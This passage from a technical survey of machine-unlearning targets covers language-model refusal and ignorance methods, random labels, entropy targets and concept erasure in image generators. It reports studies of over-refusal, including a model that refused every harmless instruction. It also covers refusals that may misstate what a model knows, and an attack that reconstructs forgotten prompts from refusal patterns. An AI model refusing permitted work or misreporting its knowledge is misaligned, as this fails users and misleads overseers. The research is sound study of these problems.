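$$v=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[a_0(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\big[a_0(x)\big]$$

where $a_0(x)$ is the original model's activation for prompt $x$. It then trains a single weight matrix in that layer to shift activations on the forget set by this difference and leave the others alone. In the form given by *TULIP* (2026), the loss is

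$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\big\|a_\theta(x)-a_0(x)-c\,v\big\|_2+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\big\|a_\theta(x)-a_0(x)\big\|_2$$

with $c$ setting the size of the shift.

The prompts in $Q$ can be harmful requests, which the model declines because of its safety training, or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of a made-up country. Harmful requests produce activations associated with following a policy, while unanswerable questions produce activations associated with ignorance. Shen and colleagues found that both worked for facts from the model's original training, but that harmful requests worked better for facts added by fine-tuning. They chose the layer at which the replies sounded most like a lack of information and least like a safety refusal. A model treated this way may say that it lacks the information because its activations resemble those for a dangerous request, so its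 statement is poor evidence that the information is missing.

The shift removes no information either. Adding the same vector to every activation preserves the differences between them, so whatever distinguished one forgotten question from another at that layer is still present in the training target. But the trained activations don't match the target exactly, and Shen and colleagues think this helps explain why subtracting the vector afterwards recovered little. The word overlap with the true answers was at most 0.16 out of 1.

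Shen and colleagues' main score also uses a different standard from the retrained model's behaviour. The score is lowest, and so best, when replies share no words with the true answers on the forget set and match them fully on the retain set. On the invented contracts, with Llama-2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8 and the retrained model 34.1. Shen and colleagues say they aim to imitate a retrained model, which they expect to say that it cannot answer. Their retrained model often guessed instead, and guesses that shared words with the true answers worsened its score.

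### Honesty after unlearning

Gu and colleagues define honest unlearning as requiring a model to remain as useful and honest as before on retained material. On forgotten material, it should lack the knowledge, say so, and keep saying so. They count three kinds of reply as dishonest: confidently reconstructing the forgotten knowledge, inventing a substitute for it, and admitting ignorance but dropping that admission when someone rewords or repeats the question. By this standard, the retrained model's answer of "English" for the French author would be dishonest, although nothing in its training was meant to mislead anyone.

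The researchers tested nine unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP. The refusal tests used about 1,200 open questions and two versions of the instructions. One told the model only that it was a helpful assistant, and the other also told it to refuse if it didn't know or wasn't confident. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer". Judged by another language model, 87.6 percent of the flagged replies were real refusals, and the program found 90.6 percent of all refusals. When a model refused, the researchers asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?"

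Methods that only remove knowledge produced few refusals, even with the extra instruction. One of them, RMU, pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. Gu and colleagues found that it removed the knowledge effectively, but the resulting model refused less often than the original model.

| Model (Zephyr-7B) | Refused at first (%) | Refused and kept to it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85 | 1.53 |
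| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| RMU, then refusal fine-tuning | 63.41 | 26.17 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 |
| BLUR (a variant of RMU), then ReVa | 64.31 | 63.00 |

Refusal fine-tuning without RMU had the opposite fault. On Llama-3-8B it raised the refusal rate from 5.92 to 15.01 percent, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell only from 71.09 to 70.70 percent. Gu and colleagues call such refusals "shallow and deceptive". "Shallow" is fair, but "deceptive" is less clearly so, because the training replies included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which a model that has the knowledge can say truthfully. If someone then asks such a model whether it is sure it doesn't know, the accurate reply is "No", which the test counts as abandoning the refusal.

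ReVa, the paper's own method, starts from a model that has already been through RMU or a similar method. It averages the model's activations for 20 questions the model can't answer, such as how many neurons are in a particular John Smith's brain, into one vector. It then trains the model to move its activations on forget text towards that vector. This should leave fewer differences between the activations than LUNAR, which shifts each one by the same amount. Without RMU first, ReVa had almost no effect, with a refusal rate of 2.43 percent and accuracy still at 64.73 percent.

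ReVa's refusal rate also fell in longer conversations, from 63.98 percent in the first of five rounds of reworded questions to 25.49 percent in the last. Gu and colleagues tested only on WMDP and didn't study whether further training brings the knowledge back.

Their multiple-choice test shows that a stated "I don't know" can be misleading. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and a Llama-3-8B model treated with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the old answers less likely, chose it 71.01 percent of the time. When they replaced that option with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, the model chose it 71.12 percent of the time. The model had learned to avoid the first four options, regardless of the fifth option's wording.

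### Joining erasure to refusal

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, try to make the refusal depend on whether the model still has an answer. They object that methods which only delete knowledge tend to leave gibberish or inventions, and that methods which only refuse leave the knowledge where an attacker can reach it. Their measure of whether an answer is available is called free energy. They compute it from the logits $z_v$, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token $v$ before turning them into probabilities:

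$$E=-\tau\log\sum_v e^{z_v/\tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ is a temperature. High scores give low energy, which Yang and colleagues read as a sign that the model has a confident answer.

Training penalizes the model whenever its energy on a forget example is below a floor or its energy on a retained example is above a ceiling. Both limits come from the original model. The floor is the energy computed from only the lower half of that model's scores, and the ceiling is the energy computed from only the upper half. After training, a program outside the network averages the highest token energies in each draft answer. If the average exceeds a threshold halfway between the typical floor and the typical ceiling, the program replaces the draft with a ready-made refusal.

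On TOFU, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 10 percent of the authors, the method scored 9.55 for erasure, compared with 0.07 for the original model and 7.34 for the best competing deletion method. It scored 7.43 on retained material, close to the original's 7.46. It flagged every question about the forgotten authors, with or without adversarial prompts, while the best separate detector caught 96.8 percent without them and 95.6 percent with them. On WMDP, the method reduced other knowledge more. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.6 percent to 25.7, about the level of chance, but accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell, from 58.5 percent to 52.6.

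Energy is an imperfect measure of ignorance. Subtracting the same number from every logit raises the energy by that number and leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a model could pass the energy test and still prefer the old answer as strongly as before. The erasure score suggests that this didn't happen, since it includes the probability of reworded true answers and a poor result on any part lowers the total. Still, the high energy on forgotten material is a product of training, so it is good evidence of missing knowledge only if other tests give the same result.

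### A refusal as a trace of what was removed

A refusal can withhold information and still reveal that the information exists. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, imagine a medical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers other questions about the patient normally but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the link. Similarly, a legal assistant that refuses only when someone asks about two particular companies could expose a planned takeover.

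Their study covered DPO, NPO and LUNAR on three benchmarks and three language models. Using only the text of the models' replies and a set of retained questions, they correctly identified what the model had forgotten in every setting with a single forgotten person, company or pair of companies. They also reconstructed an average of 86 to 95 percent of the forgotten questions, depending on the benchmark, but between a third and two fifths of their reconstructions were false alarms. Access to the retained questions is a considerable advantage that an outsider attacking a commercial model might not have.

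Au and colleagues could still recover the forgotten questions when the answers were suppressed more thoroughly. On one benchmark, the model's answers after NPO had no word overlap with the true answers, yet they recovered 96 percent of the questions. An evaluation that checks only for leaked answers would have given that model a perfect score.

The trace depends on the contrast between a refusal and the model's usual behaviour. A retrained model leaves little contrast, because it treats the missing contract like any other it has never seen. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything unfamiliar would have the same protection. Au and colleagues found the signal weakest in a case of this kind, where a LUNAR model refused questions about the forgotten author much as it refused questions about unknown authors. The objection also has less force when the topic is no secret, since a refusal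 to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous reveals only that the developer considers this dangerous.

### Over-refusal and the case for a filter

Refusals tend to spread to questions that resemble the forgotten ones. Au and colleagues saw this with pairs of companies. A model trained to refuse questions about one pair often refused questions about one of those two companies and other companies. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which a model was made to forget several real people and then tested on 20 others who were not part of the training. The model scored zero for usefulness on the test group when refusal training was combined with ordinary training on the correct answers for another 20 people. With a different retain term, designed to preserve answers, it scored 0.53.

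The retain term is therefore largely what keeps the model from refusing questions it should still answer. When Chen and colleagues removed it from their method, the model refused every retained question, compared with 1.16 percent when the term was included. The remaining errors can vary by subject, so an average can hide a subject on which the model has become much less useful. *Unlearning That Lasts* tested 400 questions on subjects close to the forgotten ones, each in ten wordings, and found refusals or broken repetitions of refusal words in 4.2 percent of the replies. The rate was 0.5 percent for questions about space missions and 9.0 percent for those about the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

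Some who favour refusal reply that developers can leave the model unchanged. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, propose "behavioral unlearning", which aims to stop a system from giving out certain information without necessarily erasing it, much like the removal defined by policy in the previous section. Their system stores a numerical summary of each request to forget. A small separate model compares each user's question with the stored requests, and the system refuses to answer if the closest match is similar enough. A new request takes effect as soon as it is stored, whereas retraining or fine-tuning could leave the information exposed for some time.

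This design also limits over-refusal. Bae and colleagues train the comparison model on pairs of questions that share most of their words but differ in meaning, and they test the whole system on similar near misses. Because the weights never change, requests can accumulate without degrading the model's other abilities. But the operator has to keep a record of everything people asked to have forgotten, and anyone who obtains the weights can bypass the protection by running the model without the filter.

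Gu and colleagues defend stated ignorance on different grounds. They want it to work for typical users who ask a question a few times, and don't claim that it stops a determined attacker. They note that even models retrained without the data can be vulnerable to strong extraction attacks. Shen and colleagues found that such a model can also use the missing facts once a user puts them in the prompt.

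## Random labels, uniform outputs and random activations

A refusal is still an answer that somebody chose for the model. If a concept is absent when the model has no information about it, the model shouldn't favour any answer. This reasoning leads to references that favour no answer, such as random labels or equal probabilities at the output, and random activations inside the network.

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, formalize the idea as a goal of zero mutual information between the new model's outputs and the original model's on the forget set. Mutual information measures how much one quantity helps to predict another, so at zero the new outputs would not help predict the old ones. A model that gave all answers equal probability on every forget example would meet this goal, because an output that never varies can't help predict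 anything.

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* adds a practical argument for equal probabilities. TOFU's comparison model never saw the authors to be forgotten, and GPT-4o judged 74 percent of that model's answers about them to be hallucinations. If a model invented facts about a real person who had asked for deletion, that person couldn't tell whether the unlearning or the model's ordinary unreliability was to blame, and might have to reveal the truth to correct the errors. Equal probabilities are a predictable target, and a developer can specify them without knowing how a retrained model would behave.

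### Random labels and incompetent teachers

Random relabelling keeps the forget examples and replaces their answers. In the form given by *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026), the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\neq y}\big[-\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim R}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

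where $\tilde y$ is a random label other than the true label $y$. If the developer keeps drawing new labels, the model minimises the first term by giving every wrong label the same probability. With $K$ labels, this is $1/(K-1)$ for each wrong one and 0 for the true one. If the developer draws each label only once, a large network can memorise it and become confidently wrong. Some versions allow the true label to come up too, which makes the target $1/K$ for every label.

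SalUn, a widely used variant, trains on random labels but changes only the weights that most affect the loss on the forget set, which it identifies by the size of their gradients. This limits the damage to other abilities, but the reference is still random labels.

Distillation from an incompetent teacher replaces the random label with another network's output. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's probabilities. A 2023 method by Vikram Chundawat and colleagues uses two teachers: the original model for retained examples, and an untrained network with random weights for forget examples. If $p_{\text{bad}}$ stands for the untrained network's output, the loss has the form

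$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{bad}}\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]$$

An untrained network usually gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes, with small arbitrary preferences that depend on its starting weights. It has learned nothing from the forget set or from any other data.

### Maximum-entropy targets

The most direct method is to train for equal probabilities. Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when all $V$ answers are equally likely. If $u$ is the uniform distribution, then

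$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,u)=\log V-H(p_\theta)$$

so moving the model towards uniform probabilities and maximising its entropy are the same thing.

In a language model, $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, often 32,000 or more. After the words "The author writes in", a model with uniform outputs would give "French" the same probability as a comma or a fragment of computer code. Text sampled from it would be gibberish. A model trained without any text about the author would still predict that the name of a language comes next.

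Several recent methods therefore flatten less. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) flattens only the tokens that carry the knowledge and leaves the grammar around them alone. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) evens out only the original model's most likely next tokens, which should mostly be answers of the right kind. *BLADE* (2026) stops training on a token once its entropy reaches a set fraction $\tau$ of the maximum:

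$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \tau\log V-H(p_t)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the forget text and $p_t$ is the model's distribution at position $t$. This avoids needless changes to tokens that are already uncertain, but high entropy doesn't guarantee that the old answer has gone. Take a vocabulary of 32,000 and a made-up setting of $\tau=0.5$, which puts the threshold at about 5.2. If the old answer keeps a probability of 0.5 and all the other tokens share the rest equally, the entropy is about 5.9. The loss would count the token as forgotten even though the model would still produce it half the time.

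A limit on the largest probability closes this loophole. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) proposes "logit flattening", which uses the largest and the average of the model's raw scores. If the largest score exceeds the average by $m$, no token can have a probability above $e^m/V$. With a vocabulary of $V=32{,}000$ tokens and $m=5$, the limit is about 0.005.

*What Should LLMs Forget* argues for using entropy by reporting that it separated memorized from fictitious knowledge more consistently than the other measures of the output distribution that the paper tried. This supports the claim that a model without the knowledge is less certain than one that memorized it, but it doesn't show that the model without the knowledge is as uncertain as possible.

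### What a model without cats sees in a cat

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of photographs, six of animals (including cats and dogs) and four of vehicles. Suppose a developer trains a model on everything except the cats and then shows it a cat. The model still has an output for "cat", but training never rewarded it, so its probability is close to zero. The picture shows fur, legs and ears, which the model has learned to associate with other animals, especially dogs. The probabilities below are made up.

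| Answer to a cat picture | Original model | Retrained without cats | Uniform | Random wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Dog | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| The four other animals | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| The four vehicles | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The uniform output has a total variation distance of 0.50 from the retrained model's output, out of a maximum of 1, and excluding "cat" from the random labels only reduces this to 0.49. Both give vehicles at least 40 percent of the probability, as if the model had forgotten what animals look like as well as what cats are. If the classes within each group are equally likely, the retrained model's entropy is about 1.4, compared with 0.3 for the original model and 2.3 for the uniform output. A model that has never seen a cat is therefore much less certain than the original, but it still gives one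 class a clearly higher probability than the others.

Real models behave similarly. *Deep Unlearning* (2023) retrained a network on CIFAR-10 without cats and found that it classified many cat pictures as dogs. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) found that a model retrained without automobiles tended to classify them as trucks.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turned this pattern into a test. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to tell trucks from other pictures using only the model's score for "truck", then counted how many automobiles it classified as trucks. The figure was 90.1 percent for models retrained without automobiles, 35.2 percent after random relabelling and 6.5 percent after SalUn. Ordinary tests did not show this difference. Accuracy on the forgotten class, averaged over all ten classes, was zero for both methods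 and for the retrained model. A stronger attack distinguished models treated with random labels from retrained ones 96.8 percent of the time, and SalUn models 97.5 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

The mismatch also affects pictures outside the forget set. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analysed random relabelling in a linear model with two classes. Random labels average out to a probability of one half, which corresponds to a score of zero. If the developer trains only on the relabelled examples, with a standard penalty on large weights, the expected score for every picture drifts towards zero. Training on the retain set as well can restore the retained examples themselves, but new pictures that resemble the forgotten ones still suffer. Write such a picture as $x=x_R+x_F$, where $x_R$ is a combination of retained examples and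 $x_F$ a combination of forgotten ones. In the limit, its score is

$$s(x)=s_{\text{retrained}}(x)-s_{\text{retrained}}(x_F)$$

Suppose the retrained model gives a new dog picture a score of 2, or 88 percent confidence, and 1.5 of that score comes from features dogs share with the forgotten cats. The unlearned model would lose that 1.5 and give the picture a score of 0.5, or 62 percent confidence. Training the model to be uncertain about cats has also lowered its confidence about dogs. Dolgova and Stich saw the same tendency in a neural network for handwritten digits. After they made it forget the digit 9, the digits with representations most similar to those of 9 lost the most accuracy compared with retraining.

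Both groups respond by choosing a better target. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues take the original model's probabilities, remove the forgotten class, and tilt the rest towards similar classes:

$$r(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta s_y}$$

Here $s_y$ is the similarity between class $y$ and the forgotten class, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. In the cat example, removing "cat" and rescaling would raise "dog" to 0.40, still short of 0.60, and the tilt would raise it further. In their test, rescaling alone scored 47.2 percent and a moderate tilt scored 82.1 percent, much closer to the retrained model's 90.1 percent. Dolgova and Stich train a small teacher on the retained pictures most like the forgotten ones, so unlike an untrained network, it has learned about similar pictures. In tests that removed part of a class, the teacher's predictions brought the unlearned model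 substantially closer to a retrained model than random labels did.

A uniform target is more realistic when nothing else the model has learned bears on the answer. A model asked for the last digit of a stranger's phone number should assign nearly equal probability to the ten digits, but not to every token in its vocabulary.

### The Streisand effect

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, use the term "Streisand effect" for unlearning that makes the forgotten examples easier to notice. The name comes from Barbra Streisand's 2003 lawsuit to suppress a photograph of her house, which made the photograph famous. They compared the entropy of several models' outputs and found that the original model was very confident on the forget set, as it was on the rest of its training data, while the retrained model was less confident. After training with random labels,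 the entropies for the forget set clustered tightly around the level expected by chance. An attacker with a collection of candidate pictures could look for the forgotten ones by checking which produced outputs at that level.

Golatkar and colleagues also found that a model retrained without 100 pictures of one CIFAR-10 class misclassified only 19.3 percent of them. On a set of celebrity faces, the figure was 15.3 percent. These results count against zero mutual information as a standard of ignorance, because the retrained CIFAR-10 model agreed with the original on about four fifths of the forgotten pictures, and its outputs would therefore help a great deal in predicting the original's.

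Models retrained without a whole class misclassified every picture in it, since they had never learned to use the label. Models trained with random labels misclassified 88.1 percent of the forgotten class on CIFAR-10 and 90.2 percent on the faces, about what guessing among ten classes would produce. They therefore named the class correctly more often than the retrained models did. They also relearned the forgotten pictures quickly, which suggests that much of the information was still in the weights.

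Consistently wrong answers can also make someone suspicious enough to work out what a model has forgotten. *NOVO* (2025) gives the example of a model that keeps classifying a cat as a train. In language models, random labels may even expose the information the model was meant to forget. *PrivUn* (2026) tested unlearning on a model trained partly on emails from the company Enron, and found that the variants of random labelling made the model leak more personal information than it had before unlearning. With the worst variant, an attack recovered 40.73 percent of the personal information.

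### How much error is right

Kurmanji and colleagues also argue that if a model's error on the forget set is noticeably higher than a retrained model's, the examples it gets wrong stand out as the ones that were removed. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 100 pictures, an error of 100 percent would have been a much stronger sign of removal than the retrained model's 19.3 percent.

Kurmanji and colleagues conclude that the right level of error on the forgotten data depends on the purpose, so methods shouldn't always aim to match a retrained model. Someone who withdraws a medical record wants nobody to find out that it was in the training data, so error above the retrained model's is harmful because it could reveal this. A developer who wants to remove a bias has no reason to hide which examples were biased, and may prefer the highest error possible. Kurmanji and colleagues found that methods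 designed to imitate retraining weren't the best at removing bias.

Their own method, SCRUB, trains the new model to stay close to the original on the retain set and to move away from it on the forget set. The forget term has no reference, so the error can keep rising. For privacy, they add a procedure called rewinding:

1. The developer sets aside examples of the same kind as the forget set that the model never trained on.
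2. SCRUB runs to the end, and the developer saves a copy of the model after each pass through the data.
3. The final model's error on the examples set aside becomes the target.
4. If the final error on the forget set is higher than this target, the developer goes back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set was closest to it.

Suppose four successive copies of the model have errors of 3, 11, 19 and 34 percent on the forget set, and the final copy misclassifies 20 percent of the examples set aside. The developer would choose the third copy, because its error is closest to 20 percent. The idea is that a model can classify unseen examples correctly only by generalising from the retain set. Rewinding to an earlier copy avoids retraining, but the target error comes from a model that unlearning has already changed. If unlearning has also made the model worse at classifying similar pictures,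 as Dolgova and Stich found with other methods, the target will be too high.

### Random activations

RMU, the method that Li and colleagues adopted for WMDP, applies the idea of randomness inside the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, give its loss, which in the notation used for LUNAR is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\big\|a_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\big\|a_\theta(x)-a_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

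The vector $u$ is random but fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets its length. The first term moves the activations for all hazardous text at one layer towards the same point. The second keeps activations on retained text where they were. If the first term reached zero, the later layers would receive the same activations for every piece of hazardous text and could not distinguish one question from another.

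A replacement value can remove information, but it may also represent something else to later layers. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared a random vector with one linked to refusal. They found the refusal vector by training a simple classifier to separate activations for harmful instructions from those for harmless ones, then taking the direction it relied on. They used each vector to make models forget the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP. Their target was the original activation plus a multiple of the vector, whereas RMU uses the random vector alone. Afterwards they gave the models harmless instructions and counted the replies that contained typical refusal phrases.

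| Model | Vector | Harmless instructions refused (%) | WMDP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None (original model) | 8.6 | 54.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | Random | 9.6 | 26.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | Refusal | 37.5 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | None (original model) | 3.8 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Random | 4.8 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal | 100.0 | 31.8 |

The two vectors lead to similar WMDP accuracy, but with the refusal vector, Llama-3-8B refused every harmless instruction, even though the forget set was unrelated to these instructions and the retain term was meant to preserve the model's other behavior. A target vector is therefore neutral only if it doesn't represent anything that the later layers use.

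A random direction is a reasonable candidate for such a vector. These models' activations have 4,096 components, and in a space that large, a direction chosen uniformly at random is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including the one for refusal (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/64). RMU's vector is less random because each of its components is a random number between 0 and 1. None are negative, so every such vector lies about 30 degrees from the one whose components are all equal. If later layers respond to that direction, drawing a different random vector won't avoid the effect.

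## The empty prompt or another concept in image generators

Image generators seem to have a built-in neutral value, the unconditional output they produce for an empty prompt. The main alternative is to redirect prompts for the forgotten concept to another concept, called an anchor.

### How guidance uses the empty prompt

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy picture $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the caption $c$. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step. Training also includes examples without captions, so the model can predict noise for an empty prompt.

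Write $\epsilon_0(x_t,c)$ for the original model's prediction with a prompt and $\epsilon_0(x_t)$ for its prediction without one. Most generators combine the two through classifier-free guidance, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, write as

$$\tilde\epsilon(x_t,c)=\epsilon_0(x_t)+\alpha\big[\epsilon_0(x_t,c)-\epsilon_0(x_t)\big]$$

With $\alpha$ above 1, guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect on the prediction. Suppose that for one value in the picture, the model predicts 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it. At $\alpha=7.5$, a common setting, the guided prediction is $0.10+7.5\times0.04=0.40$.

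Guidance therefore uses the unconditional output as the baseline for measuring a prompt's effect. This output can still include the target concept, because without a prompt the model generates the kinds of picture it was trained on. A model retrained without Van Gogh's paintings would have a slightly different unconditional output.

### Moving away from the concept

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), uses the unconditional output as a starting point and moves past it. They want the edited model to draw a picture $x$ with probability

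$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_0(x)}{P_0(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $P_0(x)$ is the original model's probability of drawing $x$ without a prompt, $P_0(c\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ shows the target concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Taking logarithms and gradients turns this into a target for noise prediction:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_0(x_t)-\eta\big[\epsilon_0(x_t,c)-\epsilon_0(x_t)\big]$$

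*FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the training loss as the squared difference between the two sides. The method needs only the name of the concept, because a frozen copy of the original model supplies the targets.

In the numerical example, with $\eta=1$, the target is $0.10-0.04=0.06$. If the prediction for the empty prompt stays the same, guidance then gives $0.10-7.5\times0.04=-0.20$, far on the other side of the unconditional value. Setting $\eta$ to zero would make the unconditional output the target. According to *All but One* (2023), the method Safe self-Distillation Diffusion maps the erased concept to the empty prompt.

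The division in ESD's formula keeps raising a picture's weight as its probability of showing the concept falls, however low that probability already is. At $\eta=1$, a picture with a 0.001 probability of being a Van Gogh gets 100 times the weight of an equally common picture with a probability of 0.1, though hardly anyone would take either for a Van Gogh. The formula therefore favours the pictures least like the concept, which may explain why, as *All but One* reports, ESD tends to replace erased concepts with completely unrelated ones.

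The result also depends on which weights the method changes. Cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt's words to regions of the picture, respond mainly when the prompt names the concept. Gandikota and colleagues train only these layers to remove an artist's style (ESD-x), so that "Van Gogh" in a prompt loses its effect while other styles mostly remain. They train the other layers (ESD-u) to remove nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

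### Redirecting to a broader category

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ask directly "what should be generated instead?" and let the user decide. The user supplies an anchor concept that is similar to the target or includes it, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. Their method, Concept Ablation, then trains the model to treat the target prompt as if it were the anchor prompt. It minimises the divergence between the two distributions of pictures, which comes down to matching noise predictions:

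$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_t\,\|\epsilon_0(x_t,a)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|\big]$$

Here $c$ is a prompt such as "a cute little Grumpy Cat", $a$ is "a cute little cat", and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. To save memory, the researchers use the current model's prediction for the anchor instead of the original model's. For each object they generate 1,000 pictures from 200 anchor prompts, and the procedure takes about five minutes per concept. They also keep training the model on the anchor, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise worsen its pictures of ordinary cats.

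Kumari and colleagues first tried raising the model's loss on pictures of the target, which made the model worse at generating closely related concepts. An anchor gives the training an endpoint, but anchor prompts can still produce the target. When they tried to remove individual pictures that the model had memorized, they asked ChatGPT for anchor prompts describing similar content, and many of these prompts still produced the memorized picture. They had to pick the prompts that did so least often and filter out the remaining copies.

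### Solving for the new weights

Some methods skip training and calculate the new weights in one step. A text encoder turns each concept into a list of numbers, its embedding, and matrices in the cross-attention layers convert this embedding into the signals that shape the picture. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduces UCE, which changes only these matrices. If $c$, $a_c$ and $b$ now stand for embeddings, a matrix $W_0$ becomes the matrix $W$ that minimises

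$$\sum_{c\in E}\|Wc-W_0a_c\|^2+\sum_{b\in P}\|Wb-W_0b\|^2+\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2$$

$E$ is the set of concepts to erase, each with an anchor $a_c$, and $P$ is a list of concepts to preserve. As *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains, the last term helps with preservation and guarantees that the solution exists:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c\in E}W_0a_cc^{\top}+\sum_{b\in P}W_0bb^{\top}+\lambda W_0\Big)\Big(\sum_{c\in E}cc^{\top}+\sum_{b\in P}bb^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

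With an empty preservation list, this method is the same as an earlier one called TIME. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) also describes MACE, which trains a small add-on for each concept and merges up to 100 of them with a similar calculation.

The solution gives some idea of why the anchor affects other concepts. Take one target and no preservation list, and scale every embedding to length 1. For another concept $b$ whose embedding has cosine similarity $\rho$ with the target's,

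$$Wb=W_0b+\frac{\rho}{1+\lambda}\,W_0(a-c)$$

The edit moves every other concept in the same direction as the target, by an amount proportional to its similarity to the target. With $\lambda=0.1$, a concept with a similarity of 0.8 moves by 73 percent of the distance between target and anchor, and one with 0.1 moves by 9 percent. An anchor closer to the target shortens that distance and so does less damage to other concepts, but an anchor identical to the target erases nothing.

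### Comparing seven kinds of target

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of target affects everything else the model can draw. Their test set, NetFive, contains 25 concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment), each with one main concept and four related ones. To find the related concepts, they generated 500 pictures of each main concept and counted how often an image classifier ranked each other label among its top ten. For the English springer, a breed of spaniel, "Clumber spaniel" appeared in the top ten for 315 of the 500 pictures and "Border collie" for 39.

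Their main measure, the detection score, is the share of 500 pictures generated for a concept in which the classifier lists that concept among its top five guesses. If $G_0(b)$ is the original model's score for concept $b$, and $G_c(b)$ is the score after erasing concept $c$, the damage is

$$\Delta(c,b)=G_0(b)-G_c(b)$$

The researchers first used the empty prompt as the target. Erasing "English springer" this way reduced its score to zero and clearly lowered the scores of the other dogs, while most unrelated concepts kept theirs. Erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Two concepts that the original model drew unreliably, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells), got worse whichever concept they erased.

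They then erased the same concept in each group with seven targets: a synonym, two related concepts, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

| Target | Damage to other concepts | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Least | Weakest |
| Related concept, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" | Least among the targets that erase well | Effective |
| Broader category, such as "dog" | Noticeable for related concepts | Slightly weaker in some cases |
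| Unrelated concept | About the same as for the empty prompt | Effective |
| Empty prompt | Large for related concepts | Effective |

In these experiments, redirecting English springers to the empty prompt affected the other concepts much as redirecting them to an unrelated object did, so the empty prompt was not especially neutral. The general pattern also held in a later version of the image generator.

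The advantage of related targets over broader categories is less certain than the other results, because a top-five score can miss mix-ups between similar things. If the edited model drew a Clumber spaniel when asked for an English setter, the classifier might still include "English setter" in its top five labels, and the setter would count as preserved. Bui and colleagues chose this measure because the classifier confuses dog breeds even in good pictures. They also report stricter measures, but only for the empty prompt.

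### Searching for the target

Choosing a target by hand for every concept would be slow, so Bui and colleagues automate the choice in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). Leaving out $x_t$ for brevity, it solves

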